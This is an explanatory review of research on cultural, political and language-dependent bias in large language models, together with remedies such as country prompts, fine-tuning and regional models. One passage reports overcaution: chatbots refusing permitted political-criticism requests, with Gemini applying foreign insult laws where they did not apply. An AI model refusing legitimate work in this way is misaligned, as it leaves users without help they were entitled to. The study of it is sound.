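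"Obsessed" is still too strong a word for most languages. The average of 577 mentions in 10,560 answers is about 5%, and much of that comes from a few languages, above all English and Chinese. Japan ranked ahead of the United States in 11 of the 22 languages that are official in neither country, and behind it in the rest. Japan also fell to third or fourth place in politics and history.

A model can also choose Japan as an example without favouring Japanese values. The study did not test moral judgements, so it does not contradict the surveys in which models answer like northern Europeans.

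### The effect of post-training

To find out when the preference for Japan arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open models before and after post-training, in English only. Because pretrained models only continue text, the researchers first showed them a few sample questions and answers, and excluded the countries in those samples from the count.

Post-training increased mentions of Japan in all eight models, from an average of 148 to 341 in 1,320 answers. This is partly because the pretrained models more often failed to name a country, but Japan's share of the answers that did name one also rose, from about 14% to 26%.

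The researchers report a similar shift towards the United States, but their figures support this claim less well. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, and its average share of the usable answers dropped from 28% to 26%. The three Qwen models, from a Chinese company, named China much more often after post-training.

Post-training raised the average number of different places named from 116 to 149, but made the mentions less evenly spread. Their normalised entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on average, and it fell in every model but one. This measure is 0 if every answer names the same place and 1 if all places are equally common.

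The OLMo models can be studied in more detail because their developers also published an intermediate version, which has been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but not the rest of post-training. The table shows how often each version named the two countries.

| Model | Country | Pretrained | After example answers | Finished |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
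| | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Japan | 35 | 453 | 386 |
| | United States | 186 | 213 | 289 |

Most of the change appeared after training on the example answers, and later training did not reverse it. The two OLMo 3 models start from the same pretrained version, which failed to name a usable country in 608 of its 1,320 answers, so their starting figures are less reliable. The difference in prompts does not seem to explain the result, because three finished models still favoured Japan and the United States when the researchers gave them the prompt written for pretrained models.

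Nobody has yet traced the preference for Japan to particular example answers. People or models that write such examples may choose Japan because its culture is distinctive and well documented, and mentioning it is unlikely to offend anyone.

Earlier research found that post-training also affects the opinions models express. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared open models' answers with people's answers to international opinion surveys. Before post-training, all the models' answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', and afterwards they were closer to Americans'. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a similar result by Rozado, in which most chatbots gave left-leaning answers on political tests while their pretrained versions were fairly neutral.

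Pretraining still matters because it supplies the knowledge that post-training selects from. A pretrained model may also look balanced only because it answers survey questions partly at random. But if post-training causes much of the narrowing, collecting more varied web text will not be enough to undo it.

### Groups within a country

A model whose answers match a country's average can still misrepresent the views of many people there. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of attitudes to public health, found that models reproduced the views of people who use the internet more accurately than those of people who don't. Models also did better for people with more education and higher incomes. This is probably because these groups write more of the text that models learn from.

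Age can matter as much as nationality. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided each country's respondents by sex, age and education, and asked models to answer as a member of each group. The Polish model Bielik's worst matches were all groups of elderly Americans, even though models match the United States best in the comparison by Liu, Kaneko and Chu.

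## Does the answer change with the language of the question?

The answer often changes in both politics and tone. Models usually describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian. The language can also determine which country a model uses as an example, as the study of Japanese culture found. But asking in Arabic does not reliably produce an answer that reflects what Arabic speakers think.

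### From state media to training data

Governments that control the media also control much of the text from which a model learns their country's language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that this already affects the answers of commercial models. The paper, published in Nature in May, combines six studies, five of them about China.

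The first study looked for the wording of Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text. Commercial developers do not disclose their training texts, so an open collection has to stand in for them. As the team explains in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the Chinese part of CulturaX has 189.5 million documents. The team compared these with news articles scripted by the state and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. For each text they counted every run of five words, then calculated the cosine similarity between texts *a* and *b*:

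similarity = Σ *a*_i *b*_i / (√Σ *a*_i² × √Σ *b*_i²)

Here *a*_i and *b*_i are the number of times run *i* occurs in the first and second text. The result is 0 if the texts share no runs and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. A document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 with any state article. Two texts that each contain 500 different runs, with no repeats, would need to share 100 of them to match.

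By this standard, 1.64% of documents (3.1 million) matched, as did 24% of those that mention the party's plenary meetings. The overall share is about 41 times that of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, though this compares wording found anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, so a developer who blocked only those sites would miss most of the material. A match shows only shared wording, so a page that quotes a state article at length to criticise it could also match.

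The second study tested whether commercial models had learned such wording. The team gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 phrases from general web text. The models completed 3% to 10% of the state-media phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they did the web phrases. This is good evidence that they had seen the wording in training, but not that it affected their answers to questions.

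### The one experiment on training data

Only the third study changed a model's training data, so it alone shows directly that state media can cause more favourable answers. The team used Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on little or no Chinese state media, according to the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They continued its pretraining on three collections: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news, and general Chinese web text.

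After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics more favourably than the unmodified model in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the unmodified model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country.

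The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, though by less. Part of the 80% may therefore come from training on Chinese text of any kind. The effect specific to scripted news is how much more it shifted the answers than the other collections did. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the effect also spread to other languages and was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, which share some tokens with Chinese.

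The experiment can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last, whereas a commercial model would normally be trained on them mixed with other data and then go through a long post-training.

### The same question in two languages

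In the fourth study in *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, researchers wrote 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions, such as whether a named leader is a good one, and asked GPT-3.5 each question in Chinese and in English. Nine bilingual raters then compared the two answers without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance. GPT-3.5 was therefore evidently not just more favourable to every government in Chinese.

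When language models judged the answers, the share of cases in which the Chinese answer was more favourable ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Questions written by researchers may be unusually pointed, so the fifth study used 822 political questions that real users had asked a chatbot in Chinese. The Chinese answer was more favourable for nearly 75% of them with Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% with GPT-4o.

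These two studies show that the language of the question causes the difference, apart from any changes in meaning that translation introduced. They don't show that state media is the reason. Patriotic text by ordinary citizens could have the same effect, and so could differences between the Chinese and English examples used in post-training.

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds beyond China. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, so that most text in the language would come from that country. They compared answers in that language with answers in English, then related the difference to each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the index rates the situation as "very serious", Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable to those in power in the local language than in English 75% of the time, compared with 54%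 where it rates the situation as "good".

This makes it less likely that the explanation is people in every country writing favorably about their own government. But the result is a correlation, and countries without a free press also differ from others in wealth, how much text they put online and how well models handle their languages, any of which could contribute.

The case for an effect on commercial models therefore depends on combining the studies. State wording is common on the web, commercial models have learned some of it, and adding such text to a small model shifts its answers in the same direction as the differences found in commercial models. The researchers say that no single study proves every step. The missing experiment would train two copies of a large model, one with the documents that match state wording and one without, and put both through the same post-training. The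 researchers also have no evidence that the companies wanted to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind.

### Results for 2026 models

The models in the Nature paper are now old, so the team repeated several of the tests on newer models for a companion website. In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The country comparison also holds for GPT-5.5.

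The gap between languages can be misleading as a measure of how favourable a model is. It was small for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. For *Cross-Model Audit*, the team therefore compared different models' answers in the same language. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength *s*_i such that

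odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*_i / *s*_j

DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer about China would be more favourable than an average model's in about 40 out of 41 comparisons.

Some of the new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. The team now leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, which removes more than a fifth of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only language models judged the answers, and several of the judges were also among the models tested. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models completed more state-media phrases than the older ones. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the team also gave the new models a clearer instruction and room for longer answers, then counted a match anywhere in the answer.

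A government's restrictions can also reach a chatbot by routes other than state media. Osmonbekov describes tests in which the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, asked ten models for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal law or laws against insulting the monarch. The board ran its tests from Australia, where those laws don't apply, so Gemini seems to have applied its knowledge of them too widely, which is a different problem from repeating a government's praise of itself.

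### Gender, climate and other political topics

Answers also vary with language on topics that have little to do with any one government. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics, including gender, immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, they requested ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones on a scale between the two. A model's middle position on immigration differs between two languages if its "neutral" text falls nearer to its own case for immigration in one than in the other.

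The researchers then calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation between neutral passages. The second column of the table shows each factor's share of the systematic differences, which make up 12% of all variation. The third column multiplies those shares by 12% to show each factor's share of all variation.

| Source of the variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
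|---|---:|---:|
| Language, including how it combines with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences between requests within a combination | – | 88.0% |

The language of the question affects the answer about five times as much as the choice of model does, but the details of the request matter far more than either. The requests varied in phrasing, genre and the aspect of the topic they asked about.

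No language was consistently on one side. Most of the language effect depended on the topic, so two languages that were far apart on democracy could be close together, or in the opposite order, on another issue. The models also resembled one another. Each model's pattern had a correlation of 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten, so a user can't avoid the effect by switching to a different company's chatbot.

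All 11 models received the same translated phrases, however, so a slightly loaded word in the Thai version could have moved them all in the same direction. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, examined this problem with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed between English and another language. The broad pattern held with new translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire.

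Other evidence suggests that the differences are smaller between closely related societies. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian and found almost no significant differences. By contrast, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven issues that divide countries with different languages, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Texts in the two languages are most likely to give opposing accounts of such issues, and the models reversed their stance between the languages in 36.7% of cases.

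### Tone in real conversations

*Claude's values across models and languages* examines how Claude's answers differ in ordinary use. Anthropic analysed 309,815 conversations from May 2026, all involving a subjective task such as giving feedback or advice. They came in equal numbers from three Claude models and from the 20 languages used most on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

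A Claude model marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in Claude's side of the conversation. Anthropic then looked for values that tend to occur together and reduced them to four axes. The table lists typical values at the two ends of each axis and the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards them.

| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
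| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences: Arabic | Responsible guidance, harm reduction: English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing: Hindi, Arabic | Accuracy, transparency: English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking: English | Brevity, compliance: Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility: Dutch | Focus on results, optimisation: Indonesian |

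The languages differed most on two pairs of traits: warmth and rigour, and candour and execution. Claude more often used humour and affirmed people's ideas in Hindi and Arabic, and more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic leaves open whether Claude should adapt its tone in this way.

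To separate the effect of language from differences in what people ask, Anthropic adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. This improves on raw averages, but Hindi and Russian speakers may also differ in age, profession or reasons for using Claude, and the adjustment covers these differences only as far as they affect those three variables.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after these adjustments. Most of the variation in the 339 values therefore lies outside the axes, so two languages with the same profile could still differ in ways the analysis misses. The 15% does not measure how much of the variation language explains.

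A more serious limitation, which The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out, is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. If it reads ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, the analysis would show a warmer Claude even where a Hindi speaker would notice nothing special. It also labelled the users' values, so a misreading could distort the adjustment too. Anthropic checked the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out remaining bias. The best next test would be for native speakers to rate a sample of the replies.

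Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that the texts in some languages come disproportionately from particular settings, such as professional writing.

### Do the answers match the speakers' views?

If a model learned people's morals along with their language, it would answer a question in Arabic with views common among Arabic speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o mini. They used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each asks how justifiable an action is on a scale from 1 to 10. The actions include divorce and dodging a bus fare.

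The model answered each question ten times in every language that the surveys used. To get a score for a country, the researchers weighted the languages by their share of the interviews there. Nigeria's score, for example, is 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo. They then calculated the distance between two countries *A* and *B* over *n* questions:

*d* = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*A*_i − *B*_i)²]

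The gap between countries was measured once in people's survey answers and once in the model's answers. If two countries are 4 points apart in the survey but 1 point apart in the model's answers, most of their disagreement is missing from the model's answers.

The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and western European countries. They tended to shrink the moral differences between Western, rich, democratic countries and the rest of the world, and to slightly increase most of the differences within each group.

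The pattern depended on the subject. In every language, the model condemned nearly all cheating, bribery and similar offences, more strictly than people do. Its answers on abortion, homosexuality, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed within the range typical of Western countries in every language. Its answers on political violence differed between languages, although people reject it almost everywhere. That last result comes from a single question, and translations of "political violence" may suggest different degrees of severity.

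This result comes from one small model from 2024, and the researchers did not test whether rewording the questions would change it. Amayuelas and colleagues provide some support from newer models, in which the differences between languages matched cultural values no better than chance. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that moral judgements varied with language but only partly followed known cultural patterns.

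Lu, Song and Zhang found, according to MIT Sloan, that OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE emphasised relationships and context more in Chinese, and independence and analysis more in English, which matches how psychologists describe the two cultures. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes that these tendencies are robust. AlKhamissi and colleagues, cited by Amayuelas and colleagues, found that models came closer to a culture's survey answers when questioned in its main language. Asking in a given language may therefore move the answer towards its speakers' views on some questions, but a user cannot tell which.

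Many countries share a language, which would be a problem even for a model that had learned the views of that language's speakers perfectly. In Vicario and colleagues' data, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all receive the model's single set of Arabic answers, so the disagreements between them disappear. Even where one country dominates a language, text in that language may reflect what people are free to publish more than what they believe. Waight and colleagues compared Chinese answers with English ones, not with the opinions of people in China, so the Chinese answers' more favourable view of the government is not evidence of its popularity.

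## Which changes to prompts, training data and models reduce the bias?

For most countries, naming the country in the prompt brings a model's survey answers closer to those of its people. Telling the model to ignore age, gender and background makes its decisions somewhat more even. Further training can change a model more, but in one experiment, training that corrected the answers for Americans made them much worse for Chinese people. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on short questions with fixed answers, so their effect on ordinary conversation is uncertain.

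### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to put a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" before the question. This does not change the model's weights, so it can only bring out what the model already learned about Jordan, including stereotypes.

Eren and colleagues tested such a sentence on five open models, using the ten survey questions and the cultural map described earlier. They then had software look for a better instruction:

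1. A second language model proposes several wordings.
2. The model under test answers the survey questions with each wording, as a citizen of each country in a training set.
3. The software calculates the average distance between these answers and those of real people, and selects the wording with the smallest distance.

They optimised the wording on 80% of the countries and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this until every country had been in the test set once. The table shows the average distance, where lower is better. The last column shows results for the best of four versions of the procedure.

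| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of …" | Optimised instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The plain sentence reduced the distance by 29% to 56%. Optimisation reduced it further for four models, but the plain sentence worked better for Llama 3.3. The quality of the proposals also mattered. When a very small model wrote them for the same procedure, the result was worse than the plain sentence for three of the five models.

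These averages hide large differences between countries. With the optimised instruction, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 points closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States, which it already resembled. For some countries the match got worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a similar result from Tao and colleagues, in which naming the country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries in later GPT models, leaving 19% to 29% with no improvement. Even if a prompt improves the average match, a company whose customers all live in countries where the match gets worse would be better off without it.

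A large improvement can also leave a large error, as it did with the optimised prompt that Khan and colleagues tested.

In practice, a chatbot also has to know which country to name, and a Nigerian student in Stockholm may not want the views of an average Swede or an average Nigerian. Someone who asks for advice doesn't necessarily want the model to answer as a fellow citizen would.

### Telling a model to decide fairly

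A prompt can also tell a model to disregard who the applicant is. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested such instructions in a project with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They used 70 requests, for things like a mortgage, a work visa or parole, with arguments on both sides. The applicant could be 25, 45 or 65, male or female, and of one of six backgrounds, such as Moroccan or African-American. The prompt either stated gender and background outright or implied them with one of four names. With two languages and six instructions, this came to

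70 × 3 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 151,200 prompts

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had to answer each one with yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability of "yes".

When the prompt stated the applicant's background, both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans over 65-year-old European-American men. The pattern was similar in English and Dutch. The largest difference was in GPT-4o's Dutch answers, where the probability of approval was 19.5 percentage points higher for African-American than for European-American applicants. That figure covers ten requests and leaves out the 60 that the model was almost certain to approve or reject. Over all 70, the gap was 3.7 points.

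The most effective instruction told the model not to use demographic information, to act as an unbiased expert and to follow a step-by-step procedure for deciding. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. All the instructions helped GPT-4o, but results for GPT-3.5 were mixed, which suggests that newer models may follow such instructions better.

On average, the instructions reduced the gap by 14.6% when the prompt stated the applicant's background but by only 8.9% when a name implied it. A model can easily disregard the words "Moroccan man", but a name or a dialect influences it less openly. The same instructions might therefore do little to reduce bias against someone whose writing sounds Bavarian, though the experiment did not include dialects.

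A smaller gap is also not always a better result, because an instruction could shrink it by making the model approve nearly everyone. An employer who tries this remedy should check how many decisions change and whether the new ones are right.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted version is

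*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *B* *A*

where *A* and *B* are much smaller tables, *r* is their shorter side and α sets the strength of the change. With 4,096 rows and columns, *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers. At *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. This makes training cheap enough for a university department or a small company.

Czolgowski and Iyasele used LoRA to fine-tune the Polish model Bielik (11 billion weights) and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B (four billion). For each model, they picked the five of 63 demographic groups that it matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained the model on the most common answers those five groups had given to other survey questions, such as those about politics and the family. Bielik's training used 1,180 examples and took under 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

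The test question was how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The training examples contained no questions about religion, so Bielik could not memorise the answers from them. The table shows how Bielik's distance from each set of groups changed. Slovaks stand in for Poles because Poland was not in that round of the survey.

| Groups | Number | Average change in distance | Closer | Further away |
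|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American, used in training | 5 | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Other American | 12 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Slovak | 23 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

Training on Americans raised Bielik's answers for every group. This brought them closer to the answers of Slovaks, who rate the importance of God almost as high as Americans do, but further from those of Chinese people, over half of whom answer 1. After training, Bielik's five worst matches were all groups of older Chinese people. The 58 groups outside the training set showed no statistically significant change overall, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the worse match for Chinese groups.

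The five American groups improved by an average of 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported effect size is −4.4, where a magnitude of 0.8 counts as large. It is the average change divided by the spread of the changes, so it is this large mainly because all five groups improved by similar amounts.

The training increased Qwen's distance from the five Chinese groups by 13.9% on average, though with only five groups this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Its distance from the other Chinese groups grew by 27.6%. Qwen's smaller size may explain this, but it also started further from its target groups and may have had stronger post-training.

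Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned something general about how these Americans answer surveys. It may instead have learned to use the ends of the scale. Before training, it gave the middling answer 5 about 90% of the time for one of the American groups, whose most common answer was 10. Training another copy on answers from a different country would help distinguish the two explanations. The result also depends on a single question.

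### Training a preference that depends on context

A model asked to name a Korean drink should prefer a Korean one. Many methods for removing stereotypes therefore have the wrong aim for much of culture, because they try to make a model treat two groups alike in every context. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on sentences with a cultural cue, such as "A representative Korean dessert drink", and sentences without one, such as "Alone at home, drinking". The model compares the same two completions for both sentences, for example *sikhye* (a Korean rice drink) and espresso.

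The score of an item *e* in a context *c* is

*s*(*e* | *c*) = log *P*(*e* | *c*) − α log *P*(*e*)

The second term corrects for how common the item is in general, and the correction is complete at α = 1, the value used in testing. Suppose the Korean sentence raises the probability of espresso from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that of *sikhye* from 0.001% to 0.05%. Espresso is still four times as probable, but its score is log 2, while that of *sikhye* is log 50.

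Training then pursues two goals. In sentences with a cue, it penalises the model by

−log σ[(*s*_local − *s*_other) / τ]

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant. The penalty falls as the local item's lead grows. In sentences without a cue, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two scores, so it is lowest when they are equal. A further term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour in these neutral sentences.

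The bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which a Western item scores higher than a local one. Ideally it would be 0 in sentences with a cue and 50 in those without. Across four models and ten language settings, it fell from 43 to 24 with a cue and averaged 50.2 without one. The table gives the averages for Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese, Hindi and Arabic.

| Model | With a cue, before | With a cue, after | Without a cue, before | Without a cue, after |
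|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.1 | 17.7 | 42.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 31.7 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.6 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 53.2 |

The test used items and sentences that the models had not seen in training. Llama's scores on five general benchmarks dropped by less than 0.4 percentage points.

For comparison, the team adapted BiasEdit, a method for removing social stereotypes. In Korean, it reduced Llama's score with a cue from 47.0 to 20.8, but the score without a cue also fell, from 49.4 to 21.8. The model had come to prefer Korean items whether or not the sentence contained a cue.

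CoCoA's average of 50.2 is near-perfect, but its individual results are uneven. Without a cue, Llama still favored Vietnamese items (36.0), while Mistral favored Western items over Korean ones (58.6). Seven of the 40 combinations of model and language needed adjusted settings. The method also treats a cue as either present or absent, whereas a real user may only hint at a culture, for instance by mentioning a mother-in-law's visit during Ramadan.

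### From test scores to conversation

A model can do better on surveys without giving more suitable advice. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their optimised prompts, which they tested only in English and only on questions with fixed answers. Lee and colleagues tested only which word a model prefers to fill a blank, not longer texts.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits carry over to other tasks. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite CultureLLM, a project in which models fine-tuned on examples based on the World Values Survey became better at tasks such as detecting offensive language. But that is very different from giving personal advice, for example to a woman whose parents oppose her marriage. In Pourdavood's experiment, telling Claude which country a user was writing from hardly changed its advice, which is a reason to doubt that the benefits extend that far. Pourdavood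 did not fine-tune Claude or tell it to answer as a citizen of that country, however, so stronger measures could still have an effect.

Researchers could test the change fairly easily by collecting real requests for advice from several countries, having a model answer them before and after the change, and asking local people to compare the answers without knowing which is which. They should include people from countries that the change was not meant to help, because the damage in Bielik appeared there.

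### Who rates the answers, and what they can choose from

Fine-tuning on a thousand survey answers is a small correction to a model already trained on a great many human ratings. A more thorough remedy is to collect those ratings from a wider range of people. Community Alignment, an open dataset that Meta researchers released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons between model answers, made by people in the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India.

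Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. They first surveyed about 15,000 people in the five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. This is a problem for anyone collecting ratings, because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. If all the answers tell the woman to follow her own wishes, a rater who thinks she should first try to win her family over has no way to say so. Adding raters from more countries would not help, because they would be choosing among versions of the same advice.

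The team's solution was to prompt a model to write a set of answers that reflected different values, instead of generating each answer independently. In their tests, this made it considerably easier for training methods to learn that people's preferences differ.

The five countries include none in Africa, the Arab world or Southeast Asia. Better ratings also don't settle what to do when people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings learns to give A the higher reward. If the developer then trains the chatbot hard to maximise that reward, it will give answer A nearly every time, and the 40% will rarely get the answer they prefer, even though their ratings were part of the dataset. To serve them, the developer would have to use information about who preferred what, for example by training separate reward models or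 letting users choose.

Translating existing examples is cheaper than recruiting raters, but it may not supply the missing values, because the content of the examples may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Jinnai in which a model trained on English examples that reflected Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese norms than one trained on Japanese examples that reflected Western norms.

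The public can also help write the rules that guide training. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which training on principles collected from the public reduced bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, with almost no loss of general ability. BBQ covers American stereotypes, so the result is weak evidence about other countries.

### Models for one country or region

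The most expensive remedy is to build a model for the people it is meant to serve. Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, was trained from scratch. Its developers say its training text covers more than 1,000 languages and is about 40% non-English. Other projects start from existing models. SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore, further trains other developers' open models for Southeast Asian languages. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, does the same for Latin America with a Llama model. CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* describes TrustLLM, an EU-funded project to develop an open model for under-represented European languages, starting with Germanic ones.

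Training an existing model further costs much less than training one from scratch, but the new model starts with the old one's tokenizer and abilities. Unless the developers replace the tokenizer, Lao text will split into as many tokens as before. One version of SEA-LION is based on Gemma 3 27B, which scored about 13 points below Gemini 3.7 Flash on the maths problems that Han and colleagues set in low-resource Southeast Asian languages. Regional training would have to make up that difference just to match Gemini 3.7 Flash on those problems. A regional model is more likely to outperform general models on questions about local law, food or customs, which depend less on general ability.

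A local model may not share local values. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that neither Bielik nor Qwen matched its own country best. This compares how well one model matches different countries, but a Polish user needs to know which of several models matches Poles best. The study's figures also allow that comparison. The table shows the average distance on the question about God before any fine-tuning, and lower numbers mean a better match.

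| Model | Slovaks | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.249 | 0.288 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.286 | 0.348 | 0.436 |

Of the three models, Bielik came closest to the Slovaks. It also came closest to the Americans and the Chinese, so it may just be better at this task, but its lead over Gemma was largest for the Slovaks. This is weak evidence for a local advantage, because it comes from one question and from Slovakia rather than Poland. None of the three is among the best general models, which a Polish user could choose instead.

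Regional models also have advantages that bias tests don't measure. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, and researchers can check the data used to train an openly documented one, whereas a government that depends on a foreign company's chatbot can't do either.

### Checking answers before users see them

An output filter checks each answer before it reaches the user, without changing the model. NeuralTrust, a company in Barcelona, and Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) are developing one. UPF's *Enabling Responsible, Inclusive Large Language Models* describes the project as a public-private collaboration supported by Spain's State Research Agency. According to El Chubut's *Desarrollan una IA que detecta el racismo y el sexismo* (2026), the project began in 2024 and should finish in 2027.

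The team trains its own language models to analyse sentences instead of holding conversations. These models score a chatbot's answer in ten categories, none of which is language or dialect: gender, age, stereotypes, religion, occupation, sexual orientation, political position, ableism, racism and general toxicity. The team aims to correct a harmful answer before the user sees it.

El Chubut reports that 56% of the healthcare answers the project analysed contained harmful conclusions based on race, and that 15% of answers showed gender bias. Without knowing which models gave these answers, and to what questions, we can't tell how often patients would get them. The prompts may have been designed to provoke biased answers. NeuralTrust also has a commercial interest in the problem. *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that it sells AI security to large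 companies and presents itself to European banks and governments as an alternative to American suppliers.

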